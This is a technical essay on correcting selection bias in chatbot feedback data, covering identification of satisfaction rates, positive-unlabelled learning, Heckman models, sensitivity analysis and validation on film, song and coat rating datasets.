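Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about travel and gets 180 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Write q for the share of users who were satisfied, r₊ for the chance that a satisfied user rates an answer, and r₋ for the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The log supplies two facts:

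q × r₊ = 1.8%

(1 − q) × r₋ = 0.8%

Two equations can't fix three unknowns. Each row of this table produces exactly the same log:

| Satisfied (q) | Satisfied users who rate (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who rate (r₋) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 4 |
| 60% | 3% | 2% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |

Any q from 1.8% to 99.2% fits the data. With a million answers, the developer would know the 1.8% and the 0.8% more precisely, but the range for q would stay almost as wide. Splitting the log into finer topics doesn't help either, because each topic has its own two counts and three unknowns.

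Statisticians say that q is not identified, which is a different problem from being estimated imprecisely. All three rows predict the same future ratings, so we can't choose between them in the usual way, by comparing how well each statistical model predicts data left out of the fit.

### Post-stratification and a test at Cisco

The earlier correction for coding and chatty answers used post-stratification, a survey method that estimates a rate within each group and then averages those rates, weighted by the groups' true sizes. It replaces the missing equation with the assumption that r₊ and r₋ are equal within each topic.

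Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, tested whether a more elaborate version could work when the two rates differ. They needed data with known verdicts, so they used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored several models' answers. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user, which made 62.5% of the answers satisfactory. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics by meaning.

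They then simulated the clicks. For each topic, they drew r₊ at random from between 2% and 12%, and κ from between 1 and 10. Only 26.2% of the ratings in the resulting log were positive.

Five of the seven methods they compared are Bayesian. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown, and updates it using the data. Most of these models are also hierarchical, so they use information from other topics when estimating a topic with few ratings.

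| Method | Assumption about r₊ and r₋ | Estimate of q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Equal, and the same for every topic | 26.2% | – |
| IPW by topic | Equal within each topic | 37.9% | – |
| Basic | Equal within each topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Corrected-Global | Different, with one q and one pair of rates overall | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |
| Enhanced | Different, but the same pair for every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
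| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Different and varying by topic, with vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Different and varying by topic, with informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

The IPW and Basic estimates are close because the two methods are nearly the same. When the weights depend only on topic, IPW amounts to post-stratification.

The Enhanced model has enough equations, with 36 counts from 18 topics and only 20 unknowns. But it assumes that users' rates are the same across topics, and the simulated users' rates varied, so it produced a narrow interval that was more than 20 points too high. A false assumption can solve the identification problem, and the developer cannot tell from the interval that the assumption is false.

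Vague priors failed for a different reason. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the estimate depends on the prior, even a vague one. Hierarchical-Sentiment gave r₊ and r₋ the same vague prior, which probably favoured a κ near 1 and so pulled the estimate back towards the raw ratings.

The informed model's priors put r₊ at around 7% (most likely between 4% and 11%) and κ at around 2.5 (most likely between 1.4 and 4.6), and its prior on q was uninformative. Its estimate was 7.7 points too low, but its interval contained the true value. Morandi and Viswanathan then repeated the simulation 50 times with fresh click rates. The informed model's interval contained the true value all 50 times, and the Basic model's never did. But the informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a product that satisfies 40% of its users from one that satisfies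 75%.

The two models predicted held-out data about equally well, even though one model's estimate was off by 8 points and the other's by 26. Morandi and Viswanathan rightly warn developers against choosing a correction by its predictive fit.

### Where the 54.8% came from

The informed model's estimate of q, 54.8%, is about midway between two values that simple arithmetic gives. Simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, and 26.2% of those ratings were positive, so 4.37% of all answers got a thumbs-up. If 7% of satisfied users rate, then q is 4.37/7, or 62%, which is almost exactly the true value. If κ is 2.5 instead, the odds identity from earlier gives a q of 47%.

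The 7% works so well because it is the mean of the simulator's own rates, which are drawn evenly from between 2% and 12%. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this prior on a representative historical window for the simulator. A real developer has no such window, since r₊ is a rate among satisfied users and the log doesn't record who was satisfied. The 50 repetitions drew their rates from the same ranges, so the prior for r₊ was centred correctly every time, and the results show only that the intervals work when the prior is right.

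For a new product, the suggested recipe sets r₊ to twice the thumbs-up rate and κ to the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, r₊ is 10% and κ is 2. But each shortcut is correct only if half of users are satisfied, so together they centre the model on 50% satisfaction whatever the observed feedback rates. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the error is tolerable for any q between 30% and 70%, which they consider wider than the plausible range for a commercial product, but the deployed system they cite as motivation had an estimated quality of 83%.

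That system is also their evidence that raw ratings can be 40 to 50 points off. The figures come from an earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, which shares an author with the Cisco paper. Morandi and Viswanathan say that the disclosure lacked a public, reproducible validation and that its core method was the Basic model. If the 83% is that model's output, it is a poor estimate of the true value, and the κ of about 9.5 calculated from it earlier is equally doubtful.

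The researchers also varied the strength of the bias by changing the highest κ a topic could have. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Highest κ | Raw average | IPW by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When verdicts don't affect who rates, IPW is almost perfect and the informed model is the worst of the three, because it uses a prior under which dissatisfied users click more. When they do click more, the order reverses. A developer would need to know κ to choose between the methods, but κ can't be determined from the log. The sweep also didn't include values of κ below 1, which are possible on a service where most ratings are positive.

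The researchers also dropped the 49% of interactions for which the clustering software found no topic, arguing that estimates for sparse groups would be unreliable. A developer who did the same with a real product would learn nothing about roughly half of the traffic, including the unusual requests.

None of this undermines the paper's central conclusion that a developer needs outside knowledge of how people use the feedback buttons, but the experiment is weaker evidence that developers already have it.

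### What a copy reveals

Copies give the developer even less information, because the developer sees only the copy rate, which is the chance that a user is satisfied, p, multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user copies, t.

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to recover both. It sorts cases into four hidden groups:

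- satisfied and active, who copy the answer
- satisfied but passive
- dissatisfied but active
- dissatisfied and passive

A copied answer must belong to the first group. An uncopied one could belong to any of the other three, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that its user was satisfied:

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If p is 80% and t is 10%, w is 78%. Copied answers have a w of 1. The reward model then trains on the loss

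−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

which is the ordinary logistic loss with an estimated verdict in place of the real one. A second model learns t in the same way, from the estimated chance that the user was active. Training alternates between updating the group probabilities and updating the two models.

The method's proof of unbiasedness assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but these are calculated from p and t, which the method is supposed to learn. Suppose users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, and the models start with p at 80% and t at 10%. Then w is 78%, and the average estimated verdict is 8% × 1 + 92% × 78%, or 80%, so training leaves p unchanged. If the models instead start with p at 40% and t at 20%, which also multiply to 8%, w is 35% and the average is 40%, so training again leaves p unchanged.

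The same happens for any pair with the right product, since pt + (1 − pt)w equals p, although a small smoothing constant in the published method changes this slightly. The loss also doesn't determine which model measures satisfaction, because swapping p and t leaves the predicted copies unchanged. In the experiments, both models were small networks of the same design attached to the same frozen language model.

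ImplicitRM still did best in the tests, but its R² was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than that of the strongest competing method on each dataset. Unlike plain IPW, these competing methods also allow for satisfied users who don't copy.

The paper's appendix shows that the task was easier than it sounds. Simulated satisfied users always acted, and dissatisfied users acted half the time but left no copy. The researchers then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of satisfied users had one. Every satisfactory answer therefore had the same chance of appearing as copied, and an answer's copy rate was proportional to its satisfaction rate. The data lacked the pattern that motivates the method, in which people copy facts but rarely copy pleasant chat.

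In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues stopped the second model from learning t, and R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. They took this drop as evidence that users' tendency to act varied between answers. But the correct t in their simulation was a constant, so a fairer comparison would have fixed t at that constant.

### When satisfaction and copying can be separated

Researchers have studied this problem for years under the name positive-unlabelled learning. Medical records, for example, list people with a diabetes diagnosis, but the people without one include undiagnosed diabetics.

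The simplest assumption is that every positive case has the same chance, t, of being labeled. Copy rates then rank answers correctly by satisfaction, and dividing a copy rate by t gives the satisfaction rate. To find t, researchers usually assume that some kind of case is certain to be positive. For example, if the most-copied kind of answer satisfies everyone and 5% of users copy it, then t is 5%, and an answer that 3% of users copy satisfies 60% of them.

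Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, let t vary. They describe the problem as ill-defined without further assumptions, because a missing label can mean either that the case was unlikely to be positive or that it was unlikely to get a label. These explanations can be separated if t depends only on a known set of features and if, for every combination of those features, some recognisable cases are certain to be positive. For example, a web page with a "buy" button is certain to be commercial.

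For a chatbot, t might depend only on topic. Suppose the best coding answers and the best chatty answers both satisfy every user, but users copy the coding answers 10% of the time and the chatty ones 0.5% of the time. A coding answer that users copy 6% of the time then satisfies 60% of them, while a chatty answer that they copy 0.4% of the time satisfies 80%. The chatty answer is better even though users copy it one-fifteenth as often. But if the best chatty answers satisfy only 80% of users, the same copy rates mean that this chatty answer satisfies 64%.

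Bekker and Davis's algorithm assigns an unlabelled case the same probability as ImplicitRM does, p(1 − t)/(1 − pt). They warn that a useless solution, in which t is 100% everywhere and p is the chance of a label, also fits the data perfectly. To avoid it, they shrink the estimates of t a little in each round. This steers the algorithm towards a more sensible answer, but the adjustment is the researchers' choice and isn't derived from the data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a similar algorithm and advises retraining the classifier with propensity weights in some cases. Wang and colleagues didn't include either algorithm in their comparison.

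Another way to separate p from t is to restrict their mathematical form. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that if p and t are both logistic functions of the features, the labels determine the two functions, but not which is which. Telling them apart requires another assumption, such as that the features have larger coefficients for satisfaction than for copying. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) also uses two logistic functions and lists the specific form as a limitation. This form would severely restrict a reward model, which is useful because it can learn patterns that a simple formula can't express.

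A developer who only needs to rank answers can assume less. Ranking by copy rate gives the right order if satisfied people are more likely to copy the answers that satisfy more people. This assumption is clearly false when comparing factual answers with casual chat. It's more plausible for two answers to the same prompt, although people may copy a neat table more often than a better answer in plain sentences.

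Outside information can replace some of these assumptions. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, point out that alternating methods like Bekker and Davis's are not guaranteed to find the true classifier. Their own method requires a confidence score for each labelled case, which is the probability that a case like it is positive. If 2% of users copy a kind of answer and a panel judges that it satisfies 80% of them, t must be 2.5% (2% divided by 80%). Dividing by t then corrects for the tendency to copy. They prove that even if the scores are systematically too high or too low, the best ranking under their method is still the true one, as long as the scores are in the right order.

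Kumagai and colleagues suggest that such scores could come from several annotators or from a language model. For a chatbot, the correction would depend on whether those judges can identify which answers users liked.

### Heckman's selection model

Economists have the same problem with wages, which they observe only for people who have jobs. In the 1970s, James Heckman proposed modelling the outcome and the selection together. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which suits thumbs ratings:

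the user is satisfied if β₀ + β₁X + ε > 0

the user leaves feedback if γ₀ + γ₁X + γ₂Z + ν > 0

X stands for recorded facts about the answer and the user. ε and ν cover everything unrecorded that affects satisfaction and the urge to rate, respectively. They are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the data are missing at random given the recorded facts. If ρ is negative, people with an unusually strong urge to rate also tend to be unusually dissatisfied.

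The important addition is Z, which affects whether people give feedback but not their verdict, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Suppose a developer invites a random half of users to rate the answer. Without the invitation, 2% of users rate and 27% of their ratings are positive. With it, 20% rate and 49% of their ratings are positive. Because the halves are random, both groups are equally satisfied on average, so the gap must come from who responds. The positive share rises with the response rate, and the model extends that curve to the point where everyone responds. These figures fit a ρ of −0.5 and a true satisfaction rate of 75%.

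*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) explains Heckman's original method to medical researchers. The method is for continuous outcomes and has two steps. The analyst first models who responds and uses the result to calculate each respondent's inverse Mills ratio, which is the average value of ν among respondents with the same X and Z. In the example, the ratio is about 2.4 at a response rate of 2% and 1.4 at 20%, and it would be zero if everyone responded. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the observed outcomes on X and this ratio, and the ratio term accounts for the effect of selection.

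Without Z, the ratio depends only on X and is often nearly linear in X, so the regression can barely distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of X itself. The assumed normal distributions still identify the answer in principle, but according to *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025), the estimates can be poor in practice. That paper's method needs neither normality nor Z, but it requires at least one recorded variable to be continuous and places other restrictions on how selection works. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) offers another such method because credible choices of Z are hard to find.

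Things that affect whether people rate a chatbot's answer can also affect their verdict. People on phones may rate less often than people on laptops, but long answers are also harder to read on a phone. Busy people may skip the rating and also have less patience with a mediocre answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating Z themselves through randomisation. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) cites work on the Moving to Opportunity housing experiment, in which researchers randomly varied how intensively they followed up participants. Chatbot researchers could randomise reminders to rate, provided that the reminders don't annoy people into giving a worse verdict.

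Even with a perfect Z, most verdicts can be missing. In the example, 80% of users give no rating even when invited, and the method infers their verdicts from the normal curve. If the invitation puts nobody off, the people who rate only when invited make up 18% of users, and 51% of them are satisfied. If the silent 80% are satisfied at the same rate, overall satisfaction is also 51%. If about 81% of the silent users are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 75%. Both possibilities match the ratings from both halves of the experiment exactly.

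Using Heckman's model to train a reward model would also require more than its single ρ, because a warm answer may discourage complaints in a way that a blunt one doesn't. To compare the two styles, a developer would have to randomise the invitations for both and estimate ρ separately for each.

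## How much hidden selection would overturn a conclusion?

A developer who can't find out how satisfied the silent users were can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much they would have to differ from the users who gave feedback for a decision to be wrong. People who know the product can then argue about whether a difference that large is likely. The analysis doesn't produce a corrected satisfaction figure.

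The finding to test is that users prefer warm answers to blunt ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 blunt answers drew 80 thumbs up and 100 down, while 10,000 warm answers drew 280 up and 90 down. But the blunt answers satisfied more people (80% against 70%).

### Assuming nothing about the silent users

The economist Charles Manski's method calculates bounds by assuming the two most extreme values for the missing verdicts. Blunt answers satisfied 0.8% of users if everyone who got one and gave no verdict was dissatisfied, and 99% if they were all satisfied. For warm answers the range is 2.8% to 99.1%, so their satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 96 percentage points lower than that of blunt answers to 98 points higher.

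With thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, the width of the range of possible thumbs-up rates among all users equals the share of users who gave no verdict. If 95% of users gave one, the range would be five percentage points wide.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, narrow the range by adding one assumption. A language model rates how well each conversation went, including those of users who gave no feedback. The ratings may be inaccurate, but the assumption is that, among users with the same true verdict and the same recorded characteristics, they are unrelated to who gave feedback.

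Suppose the judge marks a blunt conversation as resolved for 90% of users who clicked thumbs up and 30% of those who clicked thumbs down, and marks 78% of the silent conversations as resolved. If the same two rates hold among silent users, about 81% of them were satisfied, which puts satisfaction across all users at the true 80%. But silent users may write less, which would make their conversations harder to judge. If the judge marks only 85% of the satisfied silent users' conversations as resolved, the same 78% implies that 87% of all users were satisfied.

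Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues with automated systems at the Chinese retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models to simulate which customers would have left a rating, which left about half the ratings missing. The method narrowed the range of possible values for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23. Real customers may differ from the simulated ones in when they choose not to leave a rating.

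### The tipping point

By the odds identity from earlier, an answer's true odds of satisfying users are its rated odds multiplied by κ. The rated odds are 80/100 = 0.8 for blunt answers and 280/90 = 3.11 for warm ones. Blunt answers are therefore at least as good whenever

0.8 × κ(blunt) ≥ 3.11 × κ(warm), or κ(blunt) / κ(warm) ≥ 3.9

The warm style's lead disappears if the response ratio for blunt answers is 3.9 times the ratio for warm ones. In the example, the multiple is 6.7 (5 against 0.75), so the lead is false. A developer can calculate the 3.9 from four counts in the log, but wouldn't know the 6.7.

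The ratio of 3.9 is calculated from 550 clicks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 5.7. A cautious developer would therefore ask whether a ratio of 2.7 is plausible.

Closer comparisons are far more fragile. If one answer gets 63% positive ratings and another 60%, the tipping point is 1.14.

### What a large sample is worth

Extra ratings narrow the confidence interval around the tipping point but do nothing about the selection itself. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the resulting error in 2018. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) sets it out, if n of N answers have ratings,

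average of the ratings − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × SD(Y)

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdict and the feedback indicator R across all N answers, and SD(Y) is the standard deviation of the verdicts.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers, 80% of which satisfy users, and 0.1% get a rating. The square root is then 31.6 and SD(Y) is 0.4. If ρ is −0.005, the 10,000 ratings understate satisfaction by 6.3 points, while the usual 95% margin of error would be 0.8 points. A random sample with the same typical error would need only

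n / (N − n) / ρ² ≈ 40

ratings. With 100 million answers and 100,000 ratings, the figure would still be 40. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes Meng's summary: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." It also distinguishes this effective sample size from the one used earlier for uneven weights, which measures lost precision and ignores bias.

At such a low feedback rate, a correlation as small as 0.005 corresponds to a κ of about 1.4. With a κ of 2.5, the 10,000 ratings would be equivalent to about five random ones. In the smaller example, the 180 ratings of blunt answers are equivalent to about one random rating, and the 370 ratings of warm answers to about 65.

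*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to critics who applied Meng's formula to a large online survey about COVID-19. It points out that the formula leaves out errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. The second objection also applies to chatbots. A thumbs-up rate that is 20 points too low can still show that last night's release broke something, as long as users' clicking habits didn't also change overnight.

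### Bounds for a hidden factor

Epidemiologists often suspect a particular hidden factor, such as income, of affecting both who enters a study and who falls ill. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, show how large the resulting bias could be. Let group 1 be the people exposed to something and group 0 the people not exposed. In each group, a is the most by which the hidden factor can multiply the risk of the outcome. In group 1, s is the most by which some value of the factor is more common among people in the study than among people outside it. In group 0 the comparison runs the other way, from outside to inside. The observed risk ratio then exceeds the true one by a factor of at most

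[a₁s₁ / (a₁ + s₁ − 1)] × [a₀s₀ / (a₀ + s₀ − 1)]

Their main example is a Brazilian study in which mothers of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, had 73 times the odds of Zika infection. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If access to medical care changed the risk of microcephaly by a factor of up to 2 in both groups, and s₁ were 1.7 and s₀ 1.5, bias would inflate the odds ratio by a factor of at most 1.51, leaving an odds ratio of at least 48.

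Researchers who can't guess four numbers can set them all equal and ask how large they must be to explain away the whole result. For an observed risk ratio RR, the answer is

√RR + √(RR − √RR)

For Zika this is 16.6, which is larger than nearly any such association in epidemiology. If being in the study goes with higher risk in both groups, or lower risk in both, the threshold becomes

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

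which has the same form as the E-value, a popular measure of how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to explain away a result. The same formula applies when researchers want to know the effect only among people like those in the study.

Warm answers get 75.7% positive ratings and blunt ones 44.4%, a risk ratio of 1.70. The general threshold for hidden selection to explain away this ratio is 1.9, while the E-value formula gives 2.8. The lower figure applies here because raters are happier than silent users with warm answers and less happy with blunt ones. Using the E-value formula would therefore overstate how robust the finding is.

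These bounds assume that the verdict is linked to feedback only through the hidden factor. For example, patient users might be both easier to please and less likely to click. But if dissatisfaction causes the click, the hidden factor is the verdict, and a has no upper limit. The bound then becomes s₁ × s₀. In the example that is 1.085 × 1.815, or 1.97, just above the true bias of 1.95, but calculating it requires already knowing how satisfied the silent users were. For thumbs data, the κ tipping point is simpler and requires less information.

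*SelectionBias* (Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, 2023) provides software that calculates Smith and VanderWeele's bound, a sharper version of it, and a bound that uses only the observed data. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) covers selection, confounding and misclassified outcomes together, which better fits a developer whose classifier also mislabels complaints.

### Choosing by the worst case

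A developer who must pick a style can choose the one that does best under the worst bias considered plausible. Kallus and Zhou (2018) developed this approach in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* for medical records, where doctors' unrecorded reasons affect who gets a treatment. They use the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes the true odds of treatment are within a factor Γ (gamma) of the odds estimated from recorded facts. A Γ of 1 means no hidden bias, and a Γ of 2 means the true odds may be anywhere from half to double the estimate.

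The same limit can apply to feedback. Users rate 1.8% of blunt answers, so ordinary weighting counts each rating as 55.6 users. With a Γ of 2, each rating can count as 28 to 110 users, and thumbs up and thumbs down can have different weights. The true weights were 100 for thumbs up and 20 for thumbs down, which are both allowed only if Γ is at least 2.87. The table shows the satisfaction rates that each Γ allows.

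| Γ | Blunt answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 1.2 | 37–53% | 71–80% |
| 1.53 | 29–63% | 63–84% |
| 2 | 23–72% | 52–87% |
| 2.87 | 16–80% | 32–91% |
| No limit | 0.8–99% | 2.8–99.1% |

The ranges meet at a Γ of about 1.53, which is the tipping point on this scale.

Kallus and Zhou compare each new policy with a baseline, usually current practice, and pick the one whose worst-case change is best. They prove that if the true bias is within Γ, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. Suppose the chatbot is currently blunt. With a Γ of 1.2, switching to warm answers gains at least 18 points in the worst case, so the method recommends it. But the real bias is larger than 1.2, and the developer loses 10 points by switching. Above 1.53, the method correctly stays with blunt answers. If the chatbot is currently warm, the method stays with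 warm answers at every Γ, because these ratings can never guarantee that blunt ones are better. When Γ allows for strong hidden bias, the method mostly keeps the company's current policy.

Later work has tightened the bounds. In the example with a Γ of 2, weights of 110 for each thumbs-up and 28 for each thumbs-down would imply about 11,600 blunt answers, when there were only 10,000. Dividing by the total weight hides the discrepancy and gives a maximum satisfaction rate of 76% instead of 72%. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, point out that earlier methods were too pessimistic because they relaxed constraints of this kind, and use convex optimisation to restore the constraints. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a direct formula for the tightest possible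 bound, which avoids Kallus and Zhou's unstable search for the worst weights. The table already uses the tight bounds, and most of their width comes from Γ.

Hess and colleagues' main method picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome, without comparing it to a baseline. On these data it would wrongly choose warm answers at every Γ in the table. With no limit on Γ, an answer's worst case is its thumbs-up rate among all users, since all the silent users might be dissatisfied. A developer who tried to be as cautious as possible would therefore reward answers for attracting clicks, much as Meta's heart model rewarded goodbyes.

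### A cautious reward model

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general problem of feedback that fits a set of reward functions equally well. For thumbs data, an answer's true log-odds are again its score plus log κ. If κ lies between 1.5 and 6 for every answer, the worst case adds log 1.5 to every score. This doesn't change the ranking, so training on worst-case scores would favour the same answers as training on the original scores.

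Caution matters only when the developer compares two answers. Their ranking can reverse if one answer's κ is more than exp(d) times the other's, where d is the gap between their scores. That ratio is 1.22 for a gap of 0.2 and 7.4 for a gap of 2. If κ lies between 1.5 and 6, one κ can be up to four times another, so only gaps above log 4, or 1.39, are safe. A developer could ignore smaller gaps in training, or keep the old model's answer unless a new one scores higher by more than 1.39.

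With that margin, a new answer would need more than 86% positive ratings to replace one with 60%. Few rewrites of a competent answer improve it that much, so the model would learn almost nothing about tone, length or layout. Such a strict margin may be acceptable when a wrong choice could do serious harm, as with a change to how the chatbot discusses medication. When the choice is whether to use bullet points, the margin would discard useful evidence to prevent a minor mistake.

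Kallus and Zhou found the same trade-off with hormone therapy. An observational study had suggested that the treatment cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the corresponding randomised trial early because heart disease rose. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 records in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. They used blood pressure as the outcome and added an artificial treatment benefit that they could vary. When the benefit was moderate, rules from ordinary weighting did more harm than treating nobody, while the cautious rules did some good at suitable values of Γ. When treatment helped nearly everyone, the cautious rules did worse than ordinary weighting because they kept withholding it.

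To make the method less pessimistic, Kallus and Zhou also cap the total bias across all records, assuming that only some patients are exceptions. This cap is riskier for a reward model, because training favours answers whose κ is unusually low, so a cap that is reasonable for the average answer may be far too small for the answers the next model learns to give.

### Plausible values of κ and Γ

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves policymakers to set the limit on hidden bias from their prior beliefs. For chatbots, there is little evidence on which to base those beliefs. Morandi and Viswanathan cite surveys of software products, online shops and help desks in which the ratio of negative to positive feedback is between 1.5 and 6. This is a ratio of clicks, and converting it to κ requires the share of users who are satisfied. If that share is 80%, the surveys imply a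 κ between 6 and 24.

To judge a ranking, a developer needs to know how much κ could plausibly differ between two styles of answer. Morandi and Viswanathan's prior describes only how κ varies between topics. If it also applied to styles, and the two styles' κs were independent, the ratio of the two κs would exceed 3.9 about 5% of the time, and the warm style's false lead would look fairly safe. Under the same assumptions, the pair of answers rated 63% and 60% would have a 44% chance of a reversal, so the ratings would hardly help to rank them.

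Kallus and Zhou instead compare hidden factors with recorded ones. They drop each recorded variable in turn from the model of who gets treated and see how much the estimated odds change. In the hormone study, dropping any one of most variables other than age multiplied the odds by between 0.8 and 1.2. Someone who believes that no hidden factor matters more than these variables can use a Γ of about 1.2. Kallus and Zhou also test how a policy performs when the true Γ is higher than the one used in training, and find that training with 1.14 still gives protection up to 1.2.

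A chatbot developer could do the same with topic. In the earlier example, users rated 4% of coding answers and 1% of chatty ones. A model that ignored topic would estimate both rates at 2.5% and overstate the odds of a rating for chatty answers by a factor of 2.5. If a hidden factor could matter as much as topic does, Γ should be at least 2.5, well past the tipping point of 1.53. This comparison helps guard against choosing too small a Γ, but it can't set an upper limit, because the user's own annoyance may affect feedback more than anything in the log.

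### Missing from research on preference data

No published study appears to have calculated how much hidden selection would overturn a finding from language-model preference data. Studies usually assume there is no hidden selection or name it as a limitation. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks models from human choices, assumes that labels are missing at random and notes that the true ranking may be impossible to recover if they are not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list unobserved confounding as an open challenge and recommend changing how developers collect data.

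Morandi and Viswanathan advise developers to vary the assumed κ and distrust any answer that reverses within the plausible range, but they don't report doing this for their own estimate. A rough check is possible with their simulated log, in which 26.2% of ratings were positive. If a single κ applied throughout, satisfaction would be 33% at the low end of their prior's central range (κ = 1.4) and 62% at the high end (κ = 4.6), so the data don't show whether most users were satisfied.

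Chen and colleagues' study is the closest match because it covers ratings of automated dialogues. It includes a formula for widening the range when the judge's score is related to whether a user leaves a rating, but its main experiments don't apply the formula. Companies use such methods on other data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how Booking.com checks whether unrecorded differences between customers could explain an apparent effect.

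## How have the corrections fared where the true answer was known?

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong a conclusion could be, but researchers need the true answer from another source to tell whether a correction fixes it. They have had such a source for song ratings, search results, language models' reasoning and vaccination surveys. Weighting worked best when the analysts also had a few ratings that users hadn't chosen to give. Otherwise it usually left much of the error and sometimes increased it.

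### Why held-out ratings are a poor test

A test on held-out ratings can't validate a correction, because those ratings come from the same self-selected people as the rest. Morandi and Viswanathan's two models passed such a test about equally well, even though their errors against the true answer were very different.

The test can even rank the worse of two models higher. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show this in *Recommendations as Treatments*, using a table of film ratings in which they had filled every gap, so they knew the true ratings. They made two sets of faulty predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second did so for the same number of four-star films. The average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. They then hid most of the ratings, making a one-star rating 1/64 as likely to remain as a four-star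 one, since people mostly rate films they like. On the remaining ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked about 16 times better. Inverse probability weighting recovered the true errors.

Weighting did so because Schnabel and colleagues used the exact probabilities with which they had hidden the ratings. Weighting still beat no correction when they used rougher probabilities. But those estimates assumed that a rating's chance of being hidden depended only on its number of stars, which was true because the researchers had set it up that way.

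The size of the benefit in a simulation also depends partly on how strong a selection bias the researchers build in. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, studied systems that ask people which topics they like. They found no public dataset of such answers, so they simulated one. Weighting cut the squared error by 9% under weak selection and by 42% under strong selection. Under weak selection, however, it ranked topics slightly worse than the uncorrected method did.

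The simulated tests of CausalRM and ImplicitRM have the same limit. They can still help rule out methods, because a correction that fails on the selection it was designed for is unlikely to do better on data from real users.

### Songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues also ran two tests with real people. In the Yahoo dataset, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of those users also rated ten songs picked at random. For the Coat dataset, the researchers asked 290 online workers to browse a shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random.

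In both cases, the researchers trained on the self-selected ratings and tested on the random ones. Their method, matrix factorisation, learns a few numbers for each user and each item and predicts a rating from how well the user's numbers match the item's. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better. The last two rows give results for versions of a Bayesian method from other researchers.

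| Method | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, unweighted | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Matrix factorisation, weighted | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Bayesian, assuming ratings are missing at random | 2.166 | 1.220 |
| Bayesian, assuming they are not | 2.175 | 1.214 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% on Yahoo and 9% on Coat, using weights that came from very different information. For Yahoo, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how common each star rating would be if users didn't choose what to rate. Comparing this with the self-selected ratings gave the relative chance that an opinion at each star level would enter the log. The weights could therefore depend on the rating itself, unlike ordinary propensity weights.

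The Bayesian method that allowed for ratings missing not at random had no sample of random ratings, and on the Yahoo data it did no better than the version that ignored why ratings were missing. This suggests that the random ratings produced much of the gain, although the methods also differ in other ways.

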